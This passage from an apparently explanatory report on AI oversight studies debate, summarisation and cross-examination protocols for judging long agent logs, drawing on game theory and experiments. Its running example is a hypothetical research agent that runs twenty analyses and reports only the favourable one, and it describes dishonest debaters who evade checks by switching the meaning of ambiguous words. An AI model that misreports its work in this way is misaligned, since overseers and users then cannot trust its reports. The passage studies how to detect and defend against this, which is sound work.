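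Dividing a record can still help if the model extracts facts instead of repeatedly condensing prose. When Dou and colleagues had models fill in the checklist while reading the case files in pieces, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the best models' summaries. Part of the difference may be that a checklist can be longer than a summary. A checklist also works only if somebody knows beforehand what belongs on it. For the research agent, one item could be "every analysis run, with its result".

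The higher levels are still difficult for current models. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents organise scattered information into hierarchies, which is related to recursive summarisation but not the same. In all three kinds of task, the agents made more errors at the upper level than at the lower one. When they organised software design proposals, 596 of 1,250 outputs were right at the lower level and wrong at the upper one. GPT-6.1 Sol did best at the upper level. Upper-level errors matter most for a judge who reads only the top of the hierarchy.

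How the record is divided also matters. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a method that summarises each speech in a parliamentary debate, then summarises the positions, issues, arguments and proposals as separate groups before combining them. A similar method could help with agent logs. If an agent runs twenty analyses and reports only the favourable one, models that each summarise a different stretch of the logs may each see only one or two harmless-looking analyses. A model that reads all twenty results together is more likely to detect the selective reporting.

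A chain of summaries can omit a fact without anyone writing a false sentence. The lowest summary might read, "Analysis 7 found no effect, so the agent tried another subgroup." The next might read, "The agent tested several subgroups," and the top one, "The agent explored the data before running its main analysis." With citations at every level, the judge could trace that last sentence down to the log. Citations wouldn't help with a fact that has disappeared completely, because the judge would have no sentence to trace.

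The critic can work in the other direction, starting from the log entry for analysis 7. It finds the level where the null result disappeared and shows the judge the last text that includes the result and the first that omits it. With four levels, the critic needs at most four comparisons and the judge needs only one. This requires the developer to keep every intermediate summary and give the critic access to both the summaries and the logs.

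## Whether a short case favours the better summariser

A side can be wrong even if every sentence in its short case is true. Suppose a verdict should depend on 100 points of equal weight, and 60 support the critic while 40 support the agent, so the critic is right. If each side may show the judge only ten points, both can find ten true ones, and a judge who counts them sees a tie. The verdict then probably depends on how well each side chose and phrased its points.

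A somewhat higher limit doesn't solve this. The agent has forty points, so the count stays level until each side may show 41, and by then the judge is reading 81 of the 100. Ten points drawn at random would be more useful, because a judge who followed the majority of them, and tossed a coin when they split evenly, would be right about 74% of the time. Letting the parties choose what goes into the case causes more of the trouble than its shortness does.

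Points in real exchanges differ in weight, and this often helps the side that is right. If one log entry shows the agent deleting an unwelcome result, the critic can present it in a sentence, and ten points from the agent will not outweigh it. The worry that a short case favours the better summariser is most serious when the truth depends on many small points.

### A simple model of truth and skill

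A small model makes the worry more exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose the right side wins with probability

Φ(*a* + *bS*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The strength of truth, *a*, is how far the material in front of the judge favours the right side. *S* is the right side's advantage in skill, which is negative when the wrong side is the better summariser, and *b* is how much weight skill has with this judge. The table uses *b* = 0.5 and supposes that compression cuts *a* from 1 to 0.3.

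| Right side's skill advantage (*S*) | Accuracy when *a* = 1 | Accuracy when *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 93% | 79% |
| 0 | 84% | 62% |
| −1 | 69% | 42% |

The right side usually beats even a better summariser when the exchange is compressed a little, but usually loses when it is compressed heavily. Skill has the same weight (*b*) in both columns, but heavy compression reduces the advantage of being right (*a*). The wrong side wins more often than not once its skill advantage exceeds *a*/*b*, which falls from 2 to 0.6 in this example.

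Compression could also reduce *b*. A judge who sees only verified quotations, for instance, gives the parties less room for rhetoric.

Differences in summarising skill do limited harm on average if they are unrelated to which side is correct. When a developer assigns the sides at random, the better summariser is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. Average accuracy in the compressed case is then about 60%, compared with 62% when the debaters are equally skilled. The difference in skill adds noise, which is bad for whoever loses a particular case, but in this model it can't push average accuracy below 50%. Running each debate twice with the sides exchanged would remove some of that noise.

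The problem is worse if the truth itself is harder to summarise. In an earlier example, an innocent agent needed 475 words to answer a twelve-word accusation. Even a skilled debater would have the same difficulty defending that agent. The model represents this difficulty as a handicap *d* for the correct side, so the probability of a correct verdict becomes Φ(*a* − *d* + *bS*). If *a* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5, equally skilled debaters produce the correct verdict only 42% of the time. Having the debaters swap sides doesn't help, because the handicap stays with the correct answer. Training on such verdicts would steadily reward wrong answers that are easy to state.

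*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a limitation of its debates that agents may argue better for some positions whether or not those positions are true. The study does not address this problem.

### What a judge can infer from silence

A judge can do more than count the points a party shows. If the party could have shown anything and chose these ten, the judge can also infer something about what it left out. Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s, usually in settings with one informed party and evidence that nobody can fake.

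In the simplest case, sellers know the quality of their goods, can prove it, and have room to show everything. The seller with the best goods will prove it, so buyers will assume that anyone who stays silent has something worse. The second-best seller then has a reason to speak too, and so on, until buyers take silence to mean the worst quality. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if buyers are sceptical enough to treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

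The argument depends on the seller gaining from each improvement in the buyer's opinion. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail when the buyer only decides whether to buy. A good seller may then make a vague statement that is just strong enough to secure the sale, and some worse sellers can make the same statement. Similarly, if a judge simply accepts or rejects an agent's report, an agent with excellent work has little reason to prove more than acceptance requires, so a weaker agent may look the same.

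An opponent can do some of the judge's work. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between parties brings out all the relevant information. A judge who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because scepticism is enough. If the judge lacks this understanding, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or remove the judge's need for expertise and scepticism, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

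This is encouraging for debate, where the parties' interests are completely opposed. But in the example with 100 points, each side still has fifty or thirty points that it wants to show but has no space for, so the opponent's willingness to reveal them doesn't help.

When space is limited, it can help to restrict what a party may choose to present. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that under some conditions such restrictions make a party's disclosures more informative. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, explain the result with a speaker who holds several equally reliable signals and may show only one. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order, so if the speaker shows the third, the judge infers that the first two were unfavourable.

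Suppose a judge is 50% confident in a claim, and a speaker defending it shows the judge one of ten tests, each of which points the right way 60% of the time. If the speaker may show any favourable test, there is nearly always one available, so seeing it should raise the judge's confidence only to about 50.1%. Under the ordered rule, the speaker must show the first favourable test in a fixed order, so the judge learns that every earlier test was unfavourable. The judge's confidence should then be 60% if the speaker shows the first test, 50% if it is the second, and 23% if it is the fifth.

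In the running example, the user could require the agent to list its planned analyses in order before it sees any results. If the agent then reported only the fifth, the judge could assume that the first four had come out badly. The judge would need to read only the list and one result. The agent would need a way to show that it settled the list beforehand, and an honest agent that changed its plan for a good reason would need a chance to explain the change.

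### Five aspects and room for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein's main result concerns a debate small enough to solve completely. A question has five aspects, and the side supported by at least three of them should win. Each aspect is equally likely to support either side, independently of the rest, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. Both debaters know which side each aspect supports. The judge doesn't know, and has time for only two arguments, each of which proves that one aspect supports the speaker. Before the debate, the judge announces a rule for which arguments will win, chosen to give the wrong verdict in as few of the 32 combinations as possible.

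| What the judge hears | Wrong verdicts out of 32 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins with any two arguments | 10 | 31% |
| One speaker, under the best rule | 4 | 13% |
| One argument from each side at the same time, under the best rule | 5 | 16% |
| One argument and then a reply, under the best rule | 3 | 9% |
| A list of three aspects, one of which the opponent may refute | 0 | 0% |

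A judge who takes a single speaker's two arguments at face value is wrong whenever exactly two aspects support the speaker. There are ten ways to choose two aspects from five, so the judge is wrong in ten cases.

The best rule for a single speaker puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and aspects 4 and 5 in another, and requires two arguments from the same group. A speaker with three aspects in its favour deserves to win and always can, because at least two of them must be in the same group. A speaker with only two wins wrongly if both are in the same group, which happens with 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. The groups help by stopping the speaker from picking any two arguments it likes, and they have nothing to do with the subject of the debate.

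When both sides speak at once, one of the best rules arranges the aspects in a circle and lets the second debater win only by naming a neighbour of the aspect the first names. In 22 of the 32 combinations, the debater who should win can guarantee a win. In the other ten, each debater has to guess what the other will say, and the wrong one wins about half the time, which gives five errors on average.

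A debater who hears the first argument before replying doesn't have to guess. The best rule that Glazer and Rubinstein give for this case lists the replies that defeat each opening argument:

| Opening argument | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | 2 |
| Aspect 2 | 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | 4 |
| Aspect 4 | 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first debater proves aspect 2 and the second can't answer with 3 or 5, the judge knows that aspects 2, 3 and 5 all support the first debater, although nobody has mentioned 3 or 5. The rule still gives the wrong result for three combinations. A debater with only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, wrongly wins, and a debater with 1, 3 and 5 wrongly loses because the opponent can answer each of them.

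Every rule of this kind makes at least three errors. There are ten ways to have exactly three aspects, but only five opening arguments. An opening that establishes three aspects covers one of the ten ways. An opening that establishes only two covers three of the ten, but lets a debater with just those two win wrongly. If two openings establish two aspects each and the other three establish three each, the judge covers at most nine of the ten ways and so makes at least three errors, two wrong wins and one wrong loss. No other mix of openings makes fewer errors.

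In the last arrangement, the first debater lists three aspects without proving them, and the second debater wins by proving that one of them supports the second debater instead. A first debater who really has three aspects can list them safely, but one who has fewer must include a false one. The judge hears at most one proof and is never wrong, which is why it is attractive to check only one disputed claim in a long argument.

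Letting debaters concede points also eliminates the errors. The first debater can then open by either proving an aspect or conceding one. That gives ten possible openings, enough to assign a different one to each way of having exactly three aspects. So a debate format that never rewards concessions may be missing information that is easy to get.

The best rules for judging an argument and a reply look unfair. Under the rule in the table, aspect 3 does not defeat aspect 1, and aspect 1 does not defeat aspect 3, so a debater who opens with either one wins if the opponent replies with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has a pair like this. A judge who weighs each argument only by its content can't follow such a rule.

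People seem to give some replies more force than their content justifies. Glazer and Rubinstein told 58 students in Tel Aviv about two television channels and an expert's report on each weekday's programmes. One side had cited Tuesday's report, and the students could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the stronger reply, presumably because skipping Wednesday suggests that its report favoured the other side. But the students were choosing what to argue, so the result shows what they expected to be persuasive rather than how judges decide.

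### What happens when a debater misses a reply

The model assumes that nobody can present false evidence, that both debaters know everything, and that the judge sticks to the announced rule. Software that verifies quotations partly enforces the first assumption, although an accurate quotation can still mislead.

The judge doesn't always need to commit to a rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein show that if the debaters play in a certain way, the judge has no reason to depart from the best rule after hearing them. Titova and Zhang report that later research found commitment is also unnecessary when a judge faces a single speaker with verifiable evidence. But announcing the rule still has some use, because the same debate can settle into a worse pattern. If each debater gives the next favourable aspect in numerical order, and the judge draws the natural conclusions about the ones they skipped,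 the judge makes seven errors.

The assumption that both debaters know everything is the hardest to defend, because it implies that every silence is deliberate, whereas real debaters also stay silent because they overlooked something. Suppose the first debater plays perfectly but the second misses a winning reply with probability *q*. Under the best rule for an argument and a reply, the first debater then has a chance of wrongly winning in 13 more combinations, and of rightly winning in the one it used to lose wrongly. The expected number of errors rises from 3 to 3 + 12*q*, or 5.4 if the second debater misses one reply in five. If it misses more than one in twelve, the judge would do better to hear only the first debater under the best single-speaker rule, which produces four errors.

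Drawing conclusions from silence can increase the advantage of skilled debaters, which it was meant to reduce, because the judge treats a poor debater's oversight as an admission. In both the 2023 and 2024 experiments with verified quotations, honest debaters often failed to present evidence they needed. A judge who had read those failures as admissions would have been even more confident in the wrong answer.

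The list of three aspects is less affected by the second debater's mistakes. If the second debater overlooks the false item with probability *q*, the judge makes 16*q* errors, or 3.2 when *q* is one in five. The list remains better than the single-speaker rule until the second debater misses a quarter of the false items. The second debater only has to find a mistake in a short list, and doesn't have to guess which reply the judge expects.

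A judge must also be able to state and remember the rule. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later explanation of their work, Glazer and Rubinstein replace the table of replies with rules in ordinary language. If the five aspects concern five people in a row, the judge might require the reply to concern a neighbour of the first person, which leads to five errors. If the five are three men and two women, and the debaters may say only whether they mean a man or a woman, the best rule makes seven errors. If the reply may only specify someone of higher or lower rank, the best rule makes ten. All of these rules make more errors than the best single-speaker rule, which makes four and is easy to state.

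The advantage of a clever rule also shrinks as the number of aspects grows. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet extended the single-speaker case to more aspects. With 21 aspects and room for three arguments, a judge who accepts any three would be wrong almost half the time, because nearly every speaker has three aspects to cite. In preliminary experiments, they cut the error rate to 21% by dividing the aspects into seven groups of three and requiring the speaker to prove every aspect in one group. This is a large improvement, but the error rate is still high for a dispute with only 21 aspects.

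Finding the best rule can be difficult. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a judge who commits to accepting certain evidence from a single speaker. They prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find a rule guaranteed to be much more than half as accurate as the best one. A judge can guarantee half by ignoring the evidence and always giving whichever verdict is more often right. Many cases with a simpler structure are much easier, so a designer should probably look for disputes that fit a simple rule instead of trying to compute the best rule for any dispute.

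### How well people discount selected evidence

People allow for selection, but not enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn had the same shares in reverse. A sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver one ball or up to three, depending on the version of the experiment. The sender earned more when the receiver believed more strongly that the urn was red, while the receiver earned more for an accurate estimate. The sender could hide balls but not fake them, and the receiver knew how many had been drawn.

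When the sender had one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of red at 82% on average. When the sender had chosen the A from fifty balls, they put it at 64%. They were more sceptical, but when the sender could show only one of fifty balls, their estimates were still about ten percentage points too high on average.

The next table shows how much receivers learned in the versions where senders could show three balls. The measure is the correlation between receivers' estimates and the urn's true colour, where 1 would mean perfect knowledge and 0 none. The ideal receiver draws the best possible conclusions from what the actual senders did. The prediction assumes that the senders also act purely in their own interest.

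| Balls the sender had | Actual receivers | Ideal receiver | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Letting the sender choose from ten balls did no harm. A sender with the red urn can find three As among ten balls about 90% of the time, but a sender with the yellow urn can do so only about 7% of the time, so three As are excellent evidence of the red urn. With fifty balls, the sender with the yellow urn can find three As about 89% of the time, so three As are then almost no evidence of the red urn.

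This suggests that the length of the case relative to the record is what matters. Three well-chosen log entries may be good evidence that a ten-minute agent run went well, but if the run is 13 million tokens long, they may be better evidence of how well the agent searched the log. A developer who keeps the same word limit as runs get longer therefore weakens the judge's evidence, even though the judge's task looks the same.

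Some senders were also more honest than their interests required. In the version with fifty balls and three to show, Farina and colleagues classed 17% of senders as "deception averse", because they showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. This helps to explain why an ideal receiver could have reached 0.39 instead of the predicted 0.22. Training a debater to win would probably remove any such reluctance to deceive.

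A related experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave senders one or two attributes that they could disclose. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious about a missing attribute when the sender disclosed only the other one, but receivers were no more suspicious. None of these senders faced an opponent, who could have shown the bad balls or mentioned the missing attribute, so the results probably exaggerate the problem for debate. But they show that, without help, a judge won't reliably make the right allowance for what a side leaves out. The software could help, for example by telling the judge how many log entries each side had to choose from.

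### Skilled lawyers and skilled debaters

Comparing lawyers' win rates in court can't show whether better advocates win cases they should lose. Experienced lawyers can turn down weak cases, and clients with a lot at stake can pay for both a good lawyer and a thorough investigation. If specialists took only cases that any lawyer would win 60% of the time and left weaker ones to others, they would have an impressive record without any extra skill. Ratings of briefs have a similar problem, because strong facts make a good brief easier to write.

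Assigning lawyers at random would remove most of this problem, as would having several lawyers write briefs for the same case and showing each brief to different judges. Even then, finding that a lawyer's skill affects outcomes would not show whether it makes verdicts less accurate. A good lawyer might win for clients who deserved to win but would otherwise have lost, and courts have no independent way to identify those cases.

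Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Lawyer Advising in Evidence Disclosure* (Che and Severinov, 2007) models lawyers who know better than their clients how a court will see the evidence. Yet under certain conditions on the lawyers' strategies, their advice about what to disclose has no effect on verdicts. The model covers only the choice of evidence, so it doesn't cover phrasing.

Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show the court. In the model, letting a party question its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant makes verdicts worse unless there are suitable safeguards. A critic could similarly make a judge suspect an honest agent of withholding evidence by repeatedly asking what the rest of the logs contain.

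AI debates have been tested on questions with known answers, and the results are fairly favourable. In the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, 20 versions of four models debated one another in a tournament, with each pair arguing both sides. The researchers gave every debater one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. By contrast, optimising single consultants, who had no opponent, to be persuasive helped wrong answers more than right ones. Having an opponent seems to make persuasive skill favour the right answer, at least when both sides can quote from a short story.

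In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the right answer had an advantage with every debater. This advantage grew slightly as debaters became more convincing on tasks with a source text, but showed no clear trend on tasks without one. Engels and colleagues found that, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did no better against the judge. However, they treated the two debaters as one player trying to defeat the judge, so their result is weak evidence about a debate between a strong summariser and a weak one.

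In the simple model, these studies suggest that *a* is above zero in short debates with short sources. The worry is about how *a* changes as the judge sees a smaller share of the record, which the studies didn't measure.

### An experiment that swaps the summarisers

The most direct test would be to have a stronger and a weaker summariser argue the same disputes, swap sides, and repeat this at several levels of compression. The disputes would need long records and known answers. Researchers could take real agent runs, plant a serious flaw in half of them, and have one side defend each run while the other attacks it.

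Researchers would first have to measure a summariser's skill separately from whether its side is right. Khan and colleagues did this for debaters by averaging each one's results over both sides of every question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses a similar round-robin in which every pair argues both positions. Researchers should measure skill on disputes other than the ones they are studying, or the ratings would partly reflect the verdicts they are trying to explain.

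Each dispute would then go through four pairings:

- the stronger summariser is right and the weaker is wrong
- the weaker summariser is right and the stronger is wrong
- two copies of the stronger summariser argue
- two copies of the weaker summariser argue

Each side might get 10,000 words in one condition, 1,000 in the next and 100 in the last. The judge would stay the same throughout but never see the same dispute twice. This is easy to arrange with a model, but with people it requires separate groups. The researchers should also record how often the judge is right before reading anything, as Carro and colleagues did, because a judge who already knows the answer will make any format look good.

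Let *z*₊ be the number that Φ turns into the judge's accuracy when the stronger summariser is right, and *z*₋ the same for when it is wrong. If the two summarisers' skills differ by one unit, then

*a* = (*z*₊ + *z*₋)/2 and *b* = (*z*₊ − *z*₋)/2.

Suppose accuracy is 93% and 69% with long cases, and 79% and 42% with short ones. The formulas give *b* = 0.5 both times, while *a* falls from 1 to 0.3. The short cases therefore contained less truth, but the judge was no more impressed by skill, even though the gap between the pairings grew from 24 to 37 percentage points. When *a* falls, the judge needs more of the record or a better way of selecting it. Restricting style or removing free text would help more if *b* had risen. With 400 disputes in each pairing, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about four points, small enough to detect a 13-point change.

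The pairings of equal summarisers would help show whether some truths are harder to summarise. Before the debates, somebody who knows the answers could write the shortest adequate explanation of each answer. If accuracy falls faster for disputes with long explanations, even between equal summarisers, the short format is biased against truths that take longer to explain. Accuracy clearly below 50% would be stronger evidence of bias, since random differences in skill can't produce it in the model.

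The same data would show how much a debater gains by arguing for the true answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures this by having an agent argue each side separately and comparing its scores. In the example, the stronger summariser wins 93% of the long debates when it is right and 31% when it is wrong, a difference of 62 points. In the short debates it wins 79% and 58%, a difference of 21 points. A debater that can choose which answer to defend therefore gains two-thirds less from choosing the true one when the debates are short.

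Two additions would make the results more useful. The first is a condition in which the judge sees only the excerpts each side selected, without any argument, which would separate skill at choosing excerpts from skill at phrasing arguments. The second is to train the summarisers against the judge at each length and then repeat the experiment. Untrained models may not have discovered what works in 100 words, so a limit that looks safe before training could fail afterwards.

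## Checking one disputed step

Word limits, excerpts and summaries give the judge a shorter version of the whole case, whereas cross-examination has the judge check a single step. One side writes out every step of its argument, and the other names one step that it thinks is wrong. If that step is wrong, the side that wrote it loses, however well it writes. In theory, this removes the better summariser's advantage, because neither side summarises its case.

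### From questioning copies to naming a step

When Barnes and colleagues had debaters narrow a dispute claim by claim, dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by using words ambiguously. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had little space to explain the switch to the judge.

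Barnes and colleagues proposed letting a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a disputed claim. The copy knows nothing about the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the latest attack. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attacks whichever step the answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the method seemed to help in practice. People can't be copied, so they suggested untested substitutes for human debaters, such as teams of two with one partner out of the room.

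They also found that questioning copies expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. The intermediate states of such a calculation can be too long for the judge to read, and any short description of them is ambiguous. Questioning copies forces a debater to settle every detail at the start, even though nobody writes all the details down.

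*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops the version in which one debater writes out the whole calculation before the other names a mistake. This has much the same effect as questioning copies of the first debater, because that debater can no longer change the other steps to fit the challenge.

They compare this with a protocol in which the debaters repeatedly halve the dispute, as in the prime-counting example. For a calculation of a million steps, the judge has to read a description of the calculation's state in each of about 20 rounds, which comes to 20,000 words if each description is 1,000 words long. With cross-examination, the judge reads only what is relevant to one step.

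### The fewest bits a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, introduces debate query complexity as a measure of this saving. For a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits, it is the fewest bits a judge must inspect, under the best possible protocol, so that the correct side can always win. The count includes bits of both the input and the transcript, and the judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The transcript can be any length.

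The proof divides a calculation into tiny steps called gates, which together form a circuit. Each gate takes two bits, from the input or from other gates, and produces one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. The last gate gives the answer.

Suppose Alice says the answer is 0 and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if Alice's value breaks the gate's rule. He also wins if he names the last gate and Alice wrote 1 there, because that concedes Bob's answer. Otherwise Alice wins.

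If the answer is 0, Alice can write every value correctly, and Bob has no mistake to name. If it is 1, Alice must either admit this at the last gate or break a rule, because a list that follows every rule ends with the true answer. Bob can find the broken rule by running the calculation himself. Alice can't misreport the input, because the judge reads any input bit directly.

Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂(*s*) bits, so the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. A circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576, therefore needs at most 23:

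| What the judge reads | Bits |
|---|---|
| The number of the gate Bob names | 20 |
| Alice's value for that gate | 1 |
| The values of its two inputs | 2 |
| Total | 23 |

If Bob names gate 700,001, an AND gate, and Alice gave its inputs as 1 and 0 but its output as 1, the judge can see that the output should be 0. The judge doesn't need to know what the circuit was calculating. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to the number Bob uses to name a gate.

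Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a method in which the debaters work back from the last gate to an input, one level at a time. This takes one bit per level, plus one, so a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels takes 1,001 bits, while naming a gate takes 23 bits.

No protocol can do much better if every input bit can affect the answer. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits starts at one location, and each bit determines which of two locations to read next, so all the possible routes together contain at most 2*ˡ* − 1 locations. If an input bit were on none of these routes, the judge couldn't distinguish two inputs that differ only in that bit but have different answers. A debater could then win with the wrong answer for one input by arguing exactly as the honest side would for the other. The routes must therefore include all *n* input bits, so *ℓ* has to be at least log₂(*n*). For an input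 of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20.

### Which questions need only a short check

Some circuits are so large that even log₂(*s*) is large. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. O(log *n*) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large. PSPACE is the class of questions that the 2018 debate can settle in theory. The "/poly" means that the judge also gets advice, a text of polynomial length that is the same for every input of a given length.

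Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a short check is enough for these questions by starting from the 2018 debate, in which a judge reads everything and does a polynomial amount of calculation. In their version, Alice also writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob names one faulty gate in it. If that calculation takes *n*ᶜ gates, the new judge reads at most *c* log₂(*n*) + 3 bits.

The proof in the other direction assumes a judge who reads only *a* log₂(*n*) bits. There are fewer than *n*ᵃ locations across all the routes this judge could take, so a debate of polynomial length is enough. A table of polynomial size can list what the judge does after every possible sequence of bits. With this table as the advice, the question is in PSPACE/poly.

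The number of bits the judge must read depends on the problem, although the paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. Twenty is the minimum for an input of that length. If the original judge's calculation takes *n*³ gates, the guarantee is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

### Why random checks don't help here

Bob does nearly all of the searching for a gate where Alice broke a rule. Without his help, a judge could check gates at random, but if Alice broke a rule at just one of 2²⁰ gates, checking 1,000 of them would find it only about 0.1% of the time.

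Combining random choices with Bob's help doesn't improve the bound much either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must sometimes read at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits for an *n*-bit input, or 17 bits when *n* is a million. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. One side argues as it honestly would for the first input, and the other as it honestly would for the second. This produces the same transcript for both inputs, so the judge can find out who is right only by reading that bit.

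A judge who reads fewer than log₂(*n*) − 3 bits has routes to fewer than an eighth of the input bits. For at least seven-eighths of the pairs, the judge therefore gives both inputs the same verdict and is wrong about one of them, so the error rate is at least 7/16, or about 44%. A judge who picks at random between several sets of routes also has an average error rate of at least 7/16, because each set does.

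An older theorem seems to contradict this. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter too busy to hear more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some debate format lets a judge identify the winner with high probability by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate.

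However, their judge reads the whole input, and they count only the bits it reads from the debate. In AI oversight, the input would include the agent's logs, which the judge usually has no time to read. Their format also uses special codes, so that when the first player is wrong, the opponent can make the transcript differ in many places from any the judge should accept. A few random samples are then likely to reveal the problem. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, later made these coded debates much shorter. Ordinary prose does not spread errors out in this way, so a report can contain just one false sentence among thousands of true ones.

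The codes also rely on the PCP theorem, a result about checking a proof by reading a few randomly chosen bits of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that this theorem fails when a calculation uses a black box, which is how they model human judgment. Naming a disputed step still works in that case.

### What a real judge would also need

The 2026 theorem shows that suitable protocols exist, but it doesn't mean a judge can skim just any transcript. The judge needs to know the rule for each gate and where its inputs come from, and the theorem doesn't count the bits this takes. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a full wiring list would take more than 40 million bits. Software can look up the relevant entry if the argument is a computer program or a formal proof. A research report has no wiring list, so the two sides would have to agree on what each step depends on and what makes it valid.

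The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard they are to understand. Twenty-three bits is less than three typed characters, but an expert might need a day to determine a single bit, such as whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but a real critic may know that the argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

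People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions a single AI system and accepts its claim only if the claim passes a series of checks. In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks one of a schedule's *J* requirements at random. If the schedule has a conflict, this check finds one with probability at least 1/*J*. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one. If someone gets each check right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, a true claim would pass 20 checks only 36% of the time.

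In cross-examination, the judge needs to check only one step, but a mistake in that check can decide the whole case. Having several people check the step would help unless they all misunderstood it in the same way.

Honest agents also make small mistakes. In the circuit protocol, Alice loses if any gate is wrong, which is fair because she could have got them all right. But an agent that writes out 4,000 steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time has only about a 2% chance of making no mistakes. A critic could then defeat nearly any honest report of that length by finding a typing error. Appeals courts avoid this by letting the winning side argue that an error made no difference. An AI judge could allow the same argument, but deciding whether an error mattered may require reading much more than the step itself.

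### The research report, step by step

Suppose the agent in the running example must write out its work in 4,096 numbered steps, each with a reference to its logs. The critic needs only 12 bits to name a step. The critic names step 2,310, which reads, "Run 7 was a software test, so its result is not in the report." The two sides agreed beforehand that a software test is a run on made-up data. The judge opens the log for run 7, sees that the run used the real data, and decides for the critic after reading about a page.

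This works because there is a rule for the step and a log entry that settles it. The critic has a harder time if the agent doesn't mention run 7, because an agent writing a report chooses its own steps, whereas a circuit's wiring determines which values Alice must supply. The judge could require the agent to include a step that lists every run, and the critic could then disprove that step by citing a run that isn't on the list.

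Another problem is ambiguity, as in the iceberg debate. The agent might write in one step that the other nineteen runs were "exploratory", and in a later step that a report needn't include exploratory runs. If "exploratory" means that the agent was trying out different analyses, the first step is true but the second is doubtful. If it means that the runs were only software tests, the second is reasonable but the first is false. Whichever step the critic attacks, the agent can choose the meaning that makes that step true. The original form of cross-examination would help, because the critic could ask a copy of the agent what it meant before choosing which step to attack.

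The hardest case is when every analysis is correct on its own. The agent calculates twenty results correctly, copies the best one accurately, and concludes that the evidence supports its claim. The critic names the conclusion as the faulty step. Narrowing the dispute to that step doesn't make it much easier to judge, because the judge still needs to know that if there were no real effect, at least one of twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would succeed by chance about 64% of the time. The judge also has to decide whether the agent should have disclosed the other nineteen results.

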